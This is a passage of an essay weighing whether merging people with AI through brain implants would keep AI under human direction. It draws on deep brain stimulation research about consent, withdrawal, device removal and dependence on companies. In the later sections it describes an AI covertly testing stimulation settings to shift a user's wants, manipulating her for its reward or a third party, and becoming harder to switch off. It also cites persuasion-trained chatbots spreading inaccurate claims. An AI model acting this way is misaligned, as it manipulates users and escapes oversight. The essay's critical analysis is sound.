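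Fiduciary duties also depend on someone discovering breaches. A trustee who steals leaves gaps in the accounts, and an angry beneficiary can go to court. A brain interface that breached its duty might leave its user too contented to complain. The duty would then give the user little protection unless inspectors could examine the system's behaviour directly.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that developers log every update to the software that interprets brain signals or controls stimulation. Independent auditors could examine the updates, and clinicians and users could return to an earlier version that was known to work. Users could also turn functions on and off, and an adaptive stimulator could fall back to conventional settings if something went wrong.

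The essay also describes a speech implant that starts decoding a person's inner speech only after they silently think "chitty chitty bang bang". A password like this is a good way to protect someone from a device that reads brain activity, but it gives less protection from one that stimulates the brain, because the stimulation could affect whether the person wants to use the password. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of the software takes minutes, but the person may already have got used to the later version's effects or come to prefer them.

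Another safeguard is a limit built into the hardware. Fleeting and colleagues describe an early defibrillator for bystanders in which separate hardware capped the energy of the shock, whatever the algorithm calculated. A brain stimulator can have a similar cap on its current. This works because engineers can measure how much current is dangerous, but there is no equivalent cap on how far a device may change someone's wishes.

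The essay covers only medical devices under clinical supervision and explicitly excludes enhancement. Within those limits, its proposals are practical, and a regulator could adopt most of them now. They would make it easier to find out what an adaptive device had done, but not whether its target was right.

### Whose direction?

The direction assumption is about acting on the person's preferences, which today's adaptive stimulators don't do directly. They adjust the current in response to a marker, within limits a clinician sets. The patient's wishes at a given moment don't affect the current, so the woman who stiffened and fell could not have got more stimulation that morning by wishing for it.

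Patients often benefit anyway, because the clinician chose a goal that they share. It is sometimes better that the device does not respond to a patient's passing wishes, and the woman with the self-stimulator would probably have agreed once she was well. This is some evidence in favour of merging, because a machine can stimulate someone's brain all day without their approving each change and still benefit them.

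But the shared goal came from the illness. A person with Parkinson's disease, her husband, her neurologist and the manufacturer can all agree that she should be able to get out of a chair. A healthy person who merged with an AI would have no symptom to set the goal. She would have to tell the system what she wanted from the rest of her life or let it infer this from her brain activity, and nobody has found a neural marker for such wants.

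## Can a person consent to such changes, and undo them?

Most people who have deep brain stimulation can give valid consent to the operation. Whether anyone can consent in advance to wanting different things is less clear, because no one can know what that is like until it happens. The changes are also hard to reverse fully. A clinician can stop the current in seconds, but removing the electrodes requires surgery, and neither step undoes consequences such as a divorce.

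To consent to treatment, a person must receive the information that matters to the decision, understand it, have the capacity to decide, and choose voluntarily.

### What candidates hear and what they take in

The interviews by Thomson and co-workers suggested that patients and caregivers knew little about the risk of personality change. Perhaps nobody had told them, but telling people about a risk may not prepare them for it. Cavallieri and colleagues report that in Mosley's study of couples in which stimulation had caused psychiatric symptoms, both partners felt unprepared for the consequences despite receiving information before surgery.

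Shaw and colleagues report that in several studies, many patients remembered key consent information poorly after DBS. They may have understood it when they consented and forgotten it later. But a patient who has forgotten a warning about a change can't use it to recognise that change if it happens.

Hope also affects what people take in. Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that many patients see DBS as a last resort, which can create unrealistic expectations. Some have "treatment search fatigue", the exhaustion of trying one therapy after another. The problem is worse in research. In interviews described by Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, one person who had joined a brain implant trial said he "did not really focus on the end" and was just hoping for relief.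 Ethicists call it therapeutic misconception when someone treats a trial as ordinary care designed for their benefit.

Deep brain stimulation surgery can change the life of the patient's partner too, but doctors need only the patient's consent. In one small study covered by Cavallieri and colleagues' review, more than half the caregivers rated their own well-being negatively a year after the surgery.

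### Capacity and desperation

For people with Parkinson's disease, capacity is usually the easiest condition of consent to meet. Merner and colleagues report that every candidate at the Cleveland Clinic goes through neurological, neurosurgical, neuropsychological and psychological assessments. Psychiatric illness makes capacity harder to judge. Shaw and colleagues give the example of anorexia, in which a person may deny being ill or be unsure about wanting to recover, and so struggle to weigh a treatment's benefits.

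A person can also have the capacity to decide at the time of the operation but lose some of it afterwards. Vooijs and colleagues discuss a woman with depression who refused to have her device removed despite several suicide attempts linked to the treatment. Her doctors couldn't infer from the refusal alone that she was incapable of deciding, because she may have believed, perhaps correctly, that life without the device would be worse.

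Desperation doesn't seem to make consent much less voluntary, though it is sometimes said to. Someone with severe Parkinson's disease has few good options, but so does someone who needs chemotherapy, and we don't usually say that cancer patients are coerced into treatment. Desperation is more of a threat to understanding, because a person who badly needs good news may not listen to anything else.

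Unlike many DBS patients, a healthy person considering a merger would have no illness clouding her judgement and could take a year to decide. But if she were among the first to merge with an AI, she would have less information. Doctors can tell a DBS candidate what happened to thousands of earlier patients, but they would have no earlier mergers to describe to her.

### Writing down what matters beforehand

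Clinics could improve consent by making the warning more personal. The Cleveland patients were asked for a study which traits they most feared losing, and a clinic could ask the same question. It is easy to accept the warning "your personality may change" without much thought. A man who has just said that he most values his patience with his grandchildren will probably think harder about a warning that he could become irritable.

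Hurley proposes that before the operation, the patient and caregiver each describe how they see the patient's personality and identity. If the caregiver later notices a change, they can reread both descriptions together and decide what to do about the treatment. The proposal is sensible, though Hurley's thesis doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. It also requires a caregiver, and some patients don't have one. Four of the 58 patients whom the Cleveland team approached had no care partner and couldn't take part in its study.

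In the studies Cavallieri and colleagues reviewed, patients and relatives wanted to meet others who had been through DBS, and wanted help setting realistic goals. A former patient's wife can describe much better than a leaflet what it was like when her husband started spending money.

### Choosing values one has never had

Even an excellent account of someone else's experience may not be enough. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and if it can change what they care about. We normally make large decisions by imagining how each option would turn out and choosing the one we think we would prefer. Paul argues that this method fails for transformative experiences because we can't properly imagine the outcome, and by the time it arrives we may judge it by different values.

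In Paul's best-known example, a person has the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires they know say it is wonderful, but becoming a vampire may itself have made them think so.

Many DBS patients have spent time with the current off, so they can compare life with and without stimulation, and they can usually say which symptoms they were glad to lose. But some changes are hard to prepare for. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome, a disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds, who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS. Her family was concerned because her political and religious views had changed. The stimulation may not have caused the change, since people also change such views without it. If it did, no one could have told her beforehand what it would be like to hold the new beliefs.

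The evidence on brain-computer interfaces is similar. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, cite a study in which potential users hoped for more independence and sometimes worried about their data, but none expected the device to become part of their sense of self. Technical experts interviewed in China also seemed to find it hard to predict what living with an implant would feel like.

Zhao and Lin point out that serious illness and childbirth can be transformative too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Paul's argument rules out consent to DBS. People can validly decide to have a child without knowing what parenthood will be like, and a patient can likewise validly decide to have electrodes implanted.

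The comparison with parenthood is less helpful to someone who wants to merge for safety. People don't have children to preserve their values, but merging is supposed to make AI act on the values people already have. A change in values that new parents would accept as part of life could therefore mean that the merger had failed. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like. That would be a good reason for a curious person to merge, but it gives no assurance that the AI will serve what she cares about now.

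### Can a person bind their later self?

Some trials ask participants to agree, before surgery, that the device will come out when the study ends. Zhao and Lin accept that this consent can be valid when the person signs. They ask whether it still authorises the removal years later, and think there is a problem if three things are true:

- the person agreed to removal without being able to know what living with the device would be like
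- the implant has since changed them in ways that matter to the decision
- removing it would harm them in a way they couldn't fully have appreciated beforehand.

A person might try to settle the matter beforehand with an advance directive, a statement of what they want to happen to them later, usually in case they can no longer decide. A "Ulysses contract" is meant to hold even if the person objects at the time. It is named after the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens, and had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

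Zhao and Lin side with the later self because she has lived both with and without the implant, which the earlier self had not, and because she is the one who would have to undergo the surgery. Medicine generally doesn't enforce a directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind. Zhao and Lin also argue that we shouldn't presume she is less autonomous merely because her preferences changed after the implant.

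There are also reasons to favour the earlier self's decision. Ulysses was right about the Sirens because he decided what to do before he heard them. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him relies on the same idea. If people can never bind their later selves, they lose one of their few defences against a change in judgement that they foresee.

Whether to honour a person's earlier wishes depends largely on whether she was well when she stated them. Someone who signs a directive before DBS for depression is depressed when she signs it, so it would be strange to treat her wishes at that time as the authoritative ones. The teacher with the elderly father would be healthy when she signed, so the case for honouring her earlier wishes is stronger than for most patients.

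It also depends on whether the device only reads her brain activity or also writes to her brain. If it only read, her later wish to keep it would probably come from finding it useful, but if it also wrote, the wish might be one of its effects. A merger that went wrong by making people content would also make them want to stay merged, so the right to withdraw would give her little protection when she most needed it.

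Before merging, she could try to bind herself to a yearly pause instead of a removal. The system would stop writing to her brain for a month, and then a doctor would ask whether she wanted to continue. A forced month off is much easier to justify than forced surgery, and she would still make the final decision. But the pause would work only if the effects wore off within a month and she could cope without the system. Someone would also have to enforce the pause if she sincerely said she no longer saw the point.

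### Turning off the current

For most DBS patients, stopping stimulation is unpleasant but not dangerous. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* covers 210 people with DBS, of whom 28 had a battery shut down. Most of the 28 had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three became so ill that they needed intensive care.

The study reports this as 1.4% of all 210 patients, but it is nearly 11% of the 28 whose stimulation stopped. The 1.4% figure is more useful to a patient who wonders how likely this is to happen to them, and the 11% figure to a patient who is thinking of switching off the stimulation. Neither figure is precise, because stimulation stopped in only 28 people.

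The severe reaction is called DBS withdrawal syndrome. A German neurology guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, describes it as potentially life-threatening. Within hours or days of the device failing, a patient who has had DBS for a long time becomes rigid and feverish, and the body loses control of functions such as blood pressure. Adjusting dopamine medication isn't enough, but the patient recovers once effective stimulation resumes. The guideline is based on a few case reports and series.

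*Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* describes two men in their seventies who died after their generators became infected and were not replaced. A third patient died after a late replacement. Several others recovered when doctors restored the stimulation. Vooijs and colleagues also found a report of two people who developed a crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement.

These patients had advanced Parkinson's disease, and the symptoms that returned were partly due to the disease getting worse while the treatment masked it. A healthy person wouldn't have the disease, but if she had let an AI do her remembering and planning for ten years, she might also have a deficit that became visible only when the AI stopped.

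### Taking out the hardware

Switching off a DBS system leaves the electrodes in place, and removing them requires another operation. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on removing neural devices, 66 of them about DBS. Medical complications, most often infection, were cited as a reason for removal in 83% of the publications. In one study, removing a DBS system cost $12,729 on average.

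Only 12% of the publications dealt with autonomy, and they rarely gave the device users' own reasons for removal. Doctors therefore know much more about removing a device that has failed than about helping someone who wants it removed because they have changed their mind. In 44 of the publications, "explantation" (the medical term for removal) also covered replacing a battery or reinstalling the system, so it didn't always mean that the device was gone for good.

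Vooijs and colleagues also discuss an argument that consent to an implant is not consent to its removal. On this view, a patient who agreed to DBS after a warning about infection may still refuse to have an infected device taken out. Some ethicists speak of "forced explantation" when patients feel they can't influence the decision. Zhao and Lin similarly want trials to separate leaving the research from losing the device. A participant may be tired of tests and questionnaires but want to keep the implant that lets them communicate.

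### What remains afterwards

Switching off a device or surgically removing it cannot reverse everything that a person has got used to. Zhao and Lin quote a woman who learned to control a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface. She said that on about the second day of training, the robotic arm "became my arm". In conference slides, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert quotes a user who compared losing their device to the trauma of the spinal cord injury that had made it necessary.

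Nobody knows how common such reactions are. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that had systematically assessed people's psychological state before and after removal. Tu's (2026) safety review of implanted brain-computer interfaces also found incomplete long-term monitoring and little data from removed devices.

The changes in a person's life are easier to see. When the Dutch patient's mania ended, he still had his debts. Janet could switch off her stimulator, but the friends she had lost might not come back. If the teacher stopped visiting her father because of a connection and she regretted it five years later, he might already have died.

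### Rita Leggett's implant

The best-known case of someone losing a brain device is that of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who had epilepsy from birth. The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells her story. Her seizures came without warning. She once fell down some stairs and woke in hospital days later with a badly broken jaw.

She was 49 when a surgeon in Melbourne laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain in November 2010, as part of a trial by the Seattle company NeuroVista. Wires ran to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings to a device she carried. After the system recorded about half a dozen of her typical seizures, researchers tuned an algorithm to recognise the patterns in her brain activity that came before one.

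The first warning, a red light, came while she was at the hairdresser's, and she had about 15 minutes to get home and into bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, early enough for it to work, and she stopped having seizures. She told the magazine that she and the device "were calibrated together" and "became one".

In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money after spending $70 million developing and testing the technology. With no company to help if a battery failed or a lead broke, the implant had to come out. Leggett and her husband had looked into a second mortgage to keep it, according to Vooijs and colleagues, who refer to her as "patient R". Nobody offered the participants counselling after the trial. Leggett wept and said "I miss my device" when the magazine's reporter visited her six years later.

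Zhao and Lin call the removal non-voluntary, but Vooijs and colleagues write that she finally agreed to it. Both descriptions are partly true. She said yes, but the alternative was to keep an unsupported device in her head, and she could not get the option she wanted.

Her implant read her brain activity but never stimulated her brain, so electrical current can't explain why she loved the device or how she felt about losing it. She changed because she could trust the next 15 minutes of her life. People can evidently come to depend deeply on a device that only informs them. An interface that also stimulated the brain could add physical effects to that dependence.

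The warnings worked very well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Hannah Galvin, who was 22 when she joined, hated her device almost at once. It correctly detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she had been unaware of, and its constantly flashing light helped push her back into depression. She was very relieved when surgeons removed it. Galvin and Leggett had agreed to the same trial, and neither could have known beforehand how the device would affect her.

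### Depending on a company

A company can fail even when its device is useful, as NeuroVista did, and a merger with AI would be for life. If, as an illustration, the firm supporting an implant had a 5% chance each year of closing or dropping the product, the chance of this happening at some point in 30 years would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. At 1% a year, it would be about 26%. Another firm might take over the devices, but only if it had the software, the spare parts and a reason to do so.

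Researchers disagree about what they owe participants when a trial ends. Some think a duty of non-abandonment requires them to keep supporting anyone who benefits, since participants took surgical risks for the sake of others. The counterargument in Vooijs and colleagues' review is that if every early trial had to promise lifelong care and updates, the cost would prevent some from starting, and future patients would lose treatments. A compromise would be to require trials to set aside money for a fixed period of support before the first operation. This would make trials more expensive, but participants would at least know what support they could count on.

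Ownership of implants is also unsettled. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights over a device, and the AI running it, once they have become part of someone's body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that if an implant is part of a person's mind, the right to mental integrity may protect the implant too. Such a right would have given Leggett a stronger argument, but it would not have provided the money for her batteries.

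If an AI merged with a person counted as part of that person, a regulator who wanted to shut down a dangerous system would first have to justify interfering with the person's mind. A closer merger might therefore make the AI harder for anyone to turn off.

### Pressure to keep up

Healthy people would also face competitive pressure that patients mostly don't. Susan Schneider told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that she worried people would feel they had to get brain implants to stay competitive at work or at college. "Enhancement should be truly optional", she said. Phoenix, who wants people to merge, expects them to resist brain chips and then give in. That forecast may be accurate, but giving in would not show that they had consented.

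Suppose two accountants, Ana and Ben, are competing for a promotion. Each starts with 5 points and would rather not have an implant, counting the surgery and its risks as a loss of 2. If only one of them gets an implant, that person gains 4 points from the advantage and the other loses 4.

| | Ben has no implant | Ben has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana has no implant** | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
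| **Ana has an implant** | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is 2 points better off with an implant, and the same is true for Ben. So both get one and end up with 3 points each, though they would have had 5 each if neither had got one. They reach this result, which neither wanted, even if both are fully informed, competent and free from threats.

If the implants also improved each accountant's working life by 3 points, both would finish with 6, and few people would complain. Competition already pushes people into things like long degrees, and we don't usually treat this as coercion. But an accountant who regretted the implant would need brain surgery to remove it, unlike a graduate who regrets a degree. And if the firm began to assume that all its accountants had implants, Ana couldn't give hers up without risking her job.

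A merger meant to protect humanity would also affect people who refused it, people who couldn't afford it and children too young to decide. If merged people gained most of the power, or if merging made AI harder to control, those who hadn't merged would suffer the consequences. A patient's consent covers only the risks to that patient. Societies normally rely on laws and elections to handle risks to everyone else, and proponents of merging have said little about how the public would give its permission.

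### What the rules require

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the broadest international rules in November 2025, in a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. The recommendation is non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies (UN News, 2025). According to a guide from three national commissions for UNESCO, it prohibits open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology, especially of vulnerable groups. At work, employees must actively opt in, be able to opt out at any time, and have a say in how their employer introduces the technology. The recommendation also says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance.

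These provisions address Schneider's worry directly, but they are easier to apply to a headset than to an implant. An employee can opt out of a headset by taking it off, but one with electrodes in her brain may have the right to opt out and no quick way to do so. The guide is less specific about enhancement in general. It recommends that governments make sure their policies don't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

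Chile amended its constitution in 2021 so that the law must protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that handle brain data in unfair or deceptive ways. Johnson (2026) reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that lawmakers, companies and unions in California are all trying to shape how such data can be used. Much of this concerns what a device reads, so a company could follow every rule about data and still sell an implant that changed what its users wanted.

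In March 2026, China approved what Zhao and Lin describe as the world's first invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use, which helps people with paralysis move their hands. The country's 2024 ethical guidelines give research participants the right to withdraw at any time, but don't specify what withdrawal means for someone with a device in their skull. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan (a few hundred dollars) for removing an implant. Zhao and Lin worry that removal could become the default without a matching arrangement for people who want to keep theirs. They propose that doctors ask participants for consent again at regular intervals, and that ethics committees continue to review their cases after the operation. Both measures would also be useful for a merger with AI, provided that the person being asked could still answer independently.

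### The right to take a risk

Defenders of merging can reply that adults are entitled to make dangerous and irreversible choices. They join armies, emigrate, have children and enter monasteries without having to prove that their values will stay the same. Schneider, for all her doubts, told Horgan that she might try some brain chips if she had a month to live, and that she would gladly accept many enhancements if she knew she would still be herself. If the teacher understands that a merger may change her and wants it anyway, it isn't obvious that anyone else should stop her.

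This is a strong argument against banning implants for informed adults. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* argues that the decision to merge minds with machines shouldn't be left to companies and consumer choice alone. But a complete ban would also keep us from learning how such devices affect healthy people. Small trials with funded aftercare and independent follow-up would be a better way to find out.

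But the right to take a risk doesn't make the risk smaller. Proponents offer merging as a way of keeping AI under human direction. Consent can make the operation ethical, but for merging to serve that purpose, people must also be able to get out if the AI stops serving them.

By that standard, DBS supports the first half of the permission assumption much better than the second. Informed adults can consent to a device that may change them, though clinics could often improve the consent process. Patients can usually stop treatment if they still want to and have somewhere to go for help. That option is much less dependable when they have built a life around the device, when a company controls whether it keeps working, or when the device has changed what they want.

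## How far do findings from deep brain stimulation apply to a merger with AI?

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) shows that a device in the brain can change what a person wants, but it can't show how often a merger with AI would do so, because the patients, hardware and software are too different. These differences make DBS too alarming a guide to merging in some ways and too reassuring in others, especially because an AI might learn how to change someone and have a reason to do it. Experiments with chatbots are better evidence about that danger than DBS is.

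### What today's interfaces do

The best-known interfaces only read brain activity. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial in which people with quadriplegia control a computer or a robotic arm, and another in which an implant decodes words for people with severe speech impairments. The company also plans a trial of a vision implant, which would have to write to the brain, and has tested one in a blind cat.

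Neuralink has received FDA approval for a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses them (Dent, 2026). More than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies, according to Silverman. The company has promoted the implant under the name "Telepathy", but *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* points out that the device works out intended actions, such as moving a cursor or clicking, and doesn't exchange thoughts. Most of what outsiders know about the implant comes from trial registrations and the company's blog.

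Casey Harrell's speech implant is much better documented in published research. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, the software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

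Harrell used the system at home, with no researcher present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute. Of his 183,060 sentences, he rated 53% as completely correct without any changes, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% as mostly correct. He could talk with his family again and keep working.

For someone who has lost their voice, this is a large improvement. A healthy person would gain little from it, because ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. In tests, Harrell's cursor control carried 2.9 bits per second. Musk estimated that typing carries about 10, so if the two figures are comparable, a healthy typist would lose bandwidth by switching to this interface. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) summarises a November report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations,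 which found that no interface on sale had reliably raised anyone above normal human ability in real-world conditions.

Cognition is also much harder to decode than movement. In Neuroscience News, Ignacio Saez, who runs a human neurophysiology laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, explains that the brain represents movement in a compact, stable and well-mapped area, whereas attention, memory and emotion depend on activity across many regions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a decoder trained on hours of one person's brain scans produces only a paraphrase of the words that person has in mind. The decoder also needs the person's cooperation.

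Companies hope to get around this by recording from more of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph has an interest in stressing this because it is developing an alternative, which sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow. Blood flow increases where nerve cells are active. So far the company has produced a detailed picture of the brain's blood vessels, which is far short of reading thoughts. Merge Labs also wants to use ultrasound, and plans to write to the brain as well as read from it.

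### Reading alone is not merging

Most findings from DBS do not apply to a device that only reads brain activity, because it delivers no current that could make someone manic or hasty, or change their taste in music. Neuralink's current implant is such a device, so personality changes in DBS patients are the wrong evidence to cite against it. If one of its users became irritable, the more likely causes would be the surgery, the illness or the sudden change in what they could do.

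Devices that only read brain activity can still change how a person uses their brain and body. *Brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 article on how these systems work, describes the brain and the decoder as adapting to each other through feedback. Harrell at first made sounds when he tried to speak, then found it less tiring to move his face silently, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. The change was harmless, and he chose it. Researchers know less about subtler effects. According to *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare*, studies of these interfaces have paid little attention to users' self-image, agency and identity.

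A reading device can also get the person's meaning wrong. Harrell's system once produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated mostly correct. A language model can produce fluent sentences even from a poor signal, so its mistakes can look like things a person might say. But Harrell sees the words on a screen and can change them.

The same separation between Harrell and the machine means he hasn't merged with it. If he used his implant to talk to a chatbot, the two would only be having a conversation. The threads in Noland Arbaugh's motor cortex also only read his intended movements, although Vance, in the LIFE cover story, describes him as having AI fused into his brain. The AI at the other end could have any aims. A connection that made the AI's thinking part of Arbaugh's would have to write to his brain, and the DBS findings would then become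 relevant.

### Ill patients and deep targets

Disease, drugs and recovery can all change DBS patients, in addition to the stimulation itself. A healthy person who merged with AI would not have those other causes of change, so in this respect the patients' experience makes a merger look more alarming than it should.

The record is also too reassuring because their illness gives them so much to gain. Harrell explains in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which he wrote with Card, that people with ALS have "a different calculation of risk". He was losing his voice and expected to lose his livelihood with it. A healthy person with the same side effects would not have that benefit to weigh against them.

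We can't assume that healthy brains would tolerate stimulation better than patients' brains do. In a preliminary finding, stimulating a depression circuit tended to make people depressed if they weren't already.

DBS looks worse than some other kinds of stimulation because its electrodes sit where circuits for movement and emotion lie close together. A device that stimulated only the part of the cortex that registers touch might change what the user felt in one finger and do little else.

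To share in someone's thinking, an AI would have to reach the networks that support memory, emotion and decisions. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes depression and Alzheimer's disease as disruptions of such networks, so stimulating them can affect who a person is. The cortex isn't automatically safer, since one experimental DBS target for depression lies beside a part of the cortex involved in mood.

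### If crude current can change wants, could an AI do more?

Opponents of merging can argue that if simple electrical pulses can give a man a passion for Johnny Cash, a capable AI with a better interface could change people far more. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026) gives a researcher's reasons for doubting this. Kozai compares a normal brain signal to a request from one office to another, which knows who is asking and how to deal with it. Stimulation is like putting a charge on all the wires in the walls, so that the lights flicker in every office but nobody knows what the message was.

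Attempts to restore the senses support this. When researchers stimulate the hand area of the brain, a person may feel buzzing from one electrode and tapping from the next. Stimulating the visual area makes people see separate spots of light that don't form a picture. Kozai writes that it can take months to get one electrode to produce a single artificial sensation.

This is good evidence that nobody will soon write a belief or a memory into someone's brain, but much weaker evidence about changing what someone wants. Making a feeling stronger or weaker takes far less information than drawing a face. Mr B. heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, and the stimulation seems to have changed how much he liked it, although the electrodes carried no information about Cash.

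Still, the fact that a crude current can change a person does not show that an AI could change someone in a chosen direction. Nobody aimed to change Mr B.'s taste in music, and nobody could have predicted which singer he would choose. To produce a particular change, an AI would need some way of finding out which signals have which effects.

Supporters of merging can reply that a better device would be safer because it would have fewer side effects. Some evidence supports this, such as the case of the woman whose unwanted sexual desire went away once her therapist found better settings. A device that could avoid the wrong tissue would probably cause fewer accidental changes, so DBS overstates the risk of them.

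Greater precision would not prevent every side effect, because some brain tissue has more than one function. Even perfectly placed stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus could make someone decide too soon. A more precise device would also be better at deliberately changing a particular desire, so whether precision makes a merger safer depends on the aims of whoever, or whatever, controls the device.

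### A machine that learns, and may have aims

Even adaptive stimulators mostly follow a simple rule within a narrow range. An AI could instead try many signals, measure the results and keep whatever worked. Clinicians already do much the same, but an AI could do it far faster and without telling anyone what it was testing.

In an invented example, one setting of the teacher's implant makes her 0.5 points out of ten more content to stay at home on Sundays instead of visiting her father. Her contentment also varies from hour to hour for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so neither she nor anyone else would notice the effect in a single day.

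Suppose someone compares this setting with her usual one and takes *n* ratings under each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

2 × √(2/*n*)

For an effect of 0.5 to be twice the standard error, *n* must be 128, which makes 256 ratings in all. A clinic that saw her four times a year would need 64 years to collect them, while a system that could estimate her contentment every waking hour, 16 times a day, would need 16 days.

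The example assumes that the effect appears within the hour, stops when the setting changes, and shows up in something the system can measure. Slow changes in what someone values may not meet any of these conditions. But the system could find the setting without understanding her brain, so our ignorance about how stimulation works protects us less than we might expect, and the evidence from DBS greatly understates the risk.

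Deep brain stimulation is even less informative about a device with aims of its own. A pulse generator gains nothing if a patient's wishes change. The Dutch patient ran up debts as an accidental effect of stimulation, which his doctors wanted to correct, and the device did nothing to stop them. An AI rewarded for a user's satisfaction could gain by changing what satisfied her.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that an interface that detects someone's intentions early enough to move a robotic arm smoothly could also use that access to steer the person's choices for a third party's benefit. In *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism likewise says such systems could use continuous feedback to shape how people think, but acknowledges that the necessary capabilities are unevenly developed. These predictions are reasonable, but they come from thinking about incentives,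 and no DBS patient's experience could confirm or refute them.

### Clinics, shops and lifetimes

Clinics assess patients before DBS and limit the current afterwards, but a commercial merger might come with much less supervision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands already on sale, the FRENZ Brainband and Elemind, that monitor brain waves and respond with sounds meant to alter them. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, found that companies were investing heavily in interfaces for workplaces and consumers.

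Findings from DBS understate the risks of a product sold directly to users. The company may have no one who knows the users well enough to notice a change in them, and it may earn more if they use the product more. But the findings also make it seem harder to leave than it would be, at least for a device worn outside the head, since someone who dislikes a headband can stop wearing it.

The effects of long-term use are harder to judge. A person who merged with an AI at 25 might live with it for 60 years, but many DBS studies of personality followed people for only a year or so, and most patients were already in late middle age. Long-term records for newer interfaces are even sparser. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* cites one person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for about seven years.

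Short studies can miss slow changes, which would make DBS look safer than it is. They can also make a temporary problem look permanent, such as hypomania after DBS, which often passes. Without much longer studies, we can't tell which error is larger.

### What the DBS record is good for

The DBS record is strongest as proof of what stimulation can do. One well-documented case is enough to show that it can change what a person wants without the person noticing, even if the patient was ill and the electrode was in the nucleus accumbens. The same could happen with any device that writes to circuits involved in wanting, but this evidence doesn't apply to a device that only reads signals for movement or speech.

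The DBS record is nearly useless for estimating how often such changes would happen after a merger. Healthy users and better hardware would tend to lower the rate, while software that learns and conflicting aims would tend to raise it. Nobody knows how large any of these effects would be, so we can't correct the DBS figures for them.

We couldn't work out the lifetime risk from the first-year risk alone, even if we knew it exactly. Suppose that in their first year, 8% of merged people had a change they would have rejected, about the proportion of Cleveland patients who declined in a trait they valued. If the whole risk came from the operation and the first settings, the figure would still be 8% after 40 years. If the same risk recurred independently every year, about 96% (1 − 0.92⁴⁰) would have had at least one such change by then. Studies of implanted interfaces can't yet settle the question,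 because their groups of participants are small and sometimes overlap, according to Tu.

DBS is more useful as a model for the institutions around a merger. It would make sense to ask people beforehand what they most fear losing, listen to their partners, cap the current and pay for aftercare, because these measures address problems people have with any powerful device. Participants in implant trials have begun to write such lessons down. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) offers recommendations in 13 areas, including informed consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial ends, as a first step towards a code of practice.

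These institutions work best when somebody complains, so a regulator for merged AI would also need to inspect software that every user is pleased with.

### Are chatbots and feeds better evidence?

Altman counts social media feeds and close friendships with chatbots as forms of merging. If he is right, studies of merging can already draw on healthy people who use commercial software that learns, and there are far more of them than any implant trial could enroll. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different versions of the software, which is much harder to do with brain surgery.

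In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect on people's views by as much as 51%, and giving it better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So developers can deliberately make an AI more persuasive, and the people it convinces may come to believe false claims.

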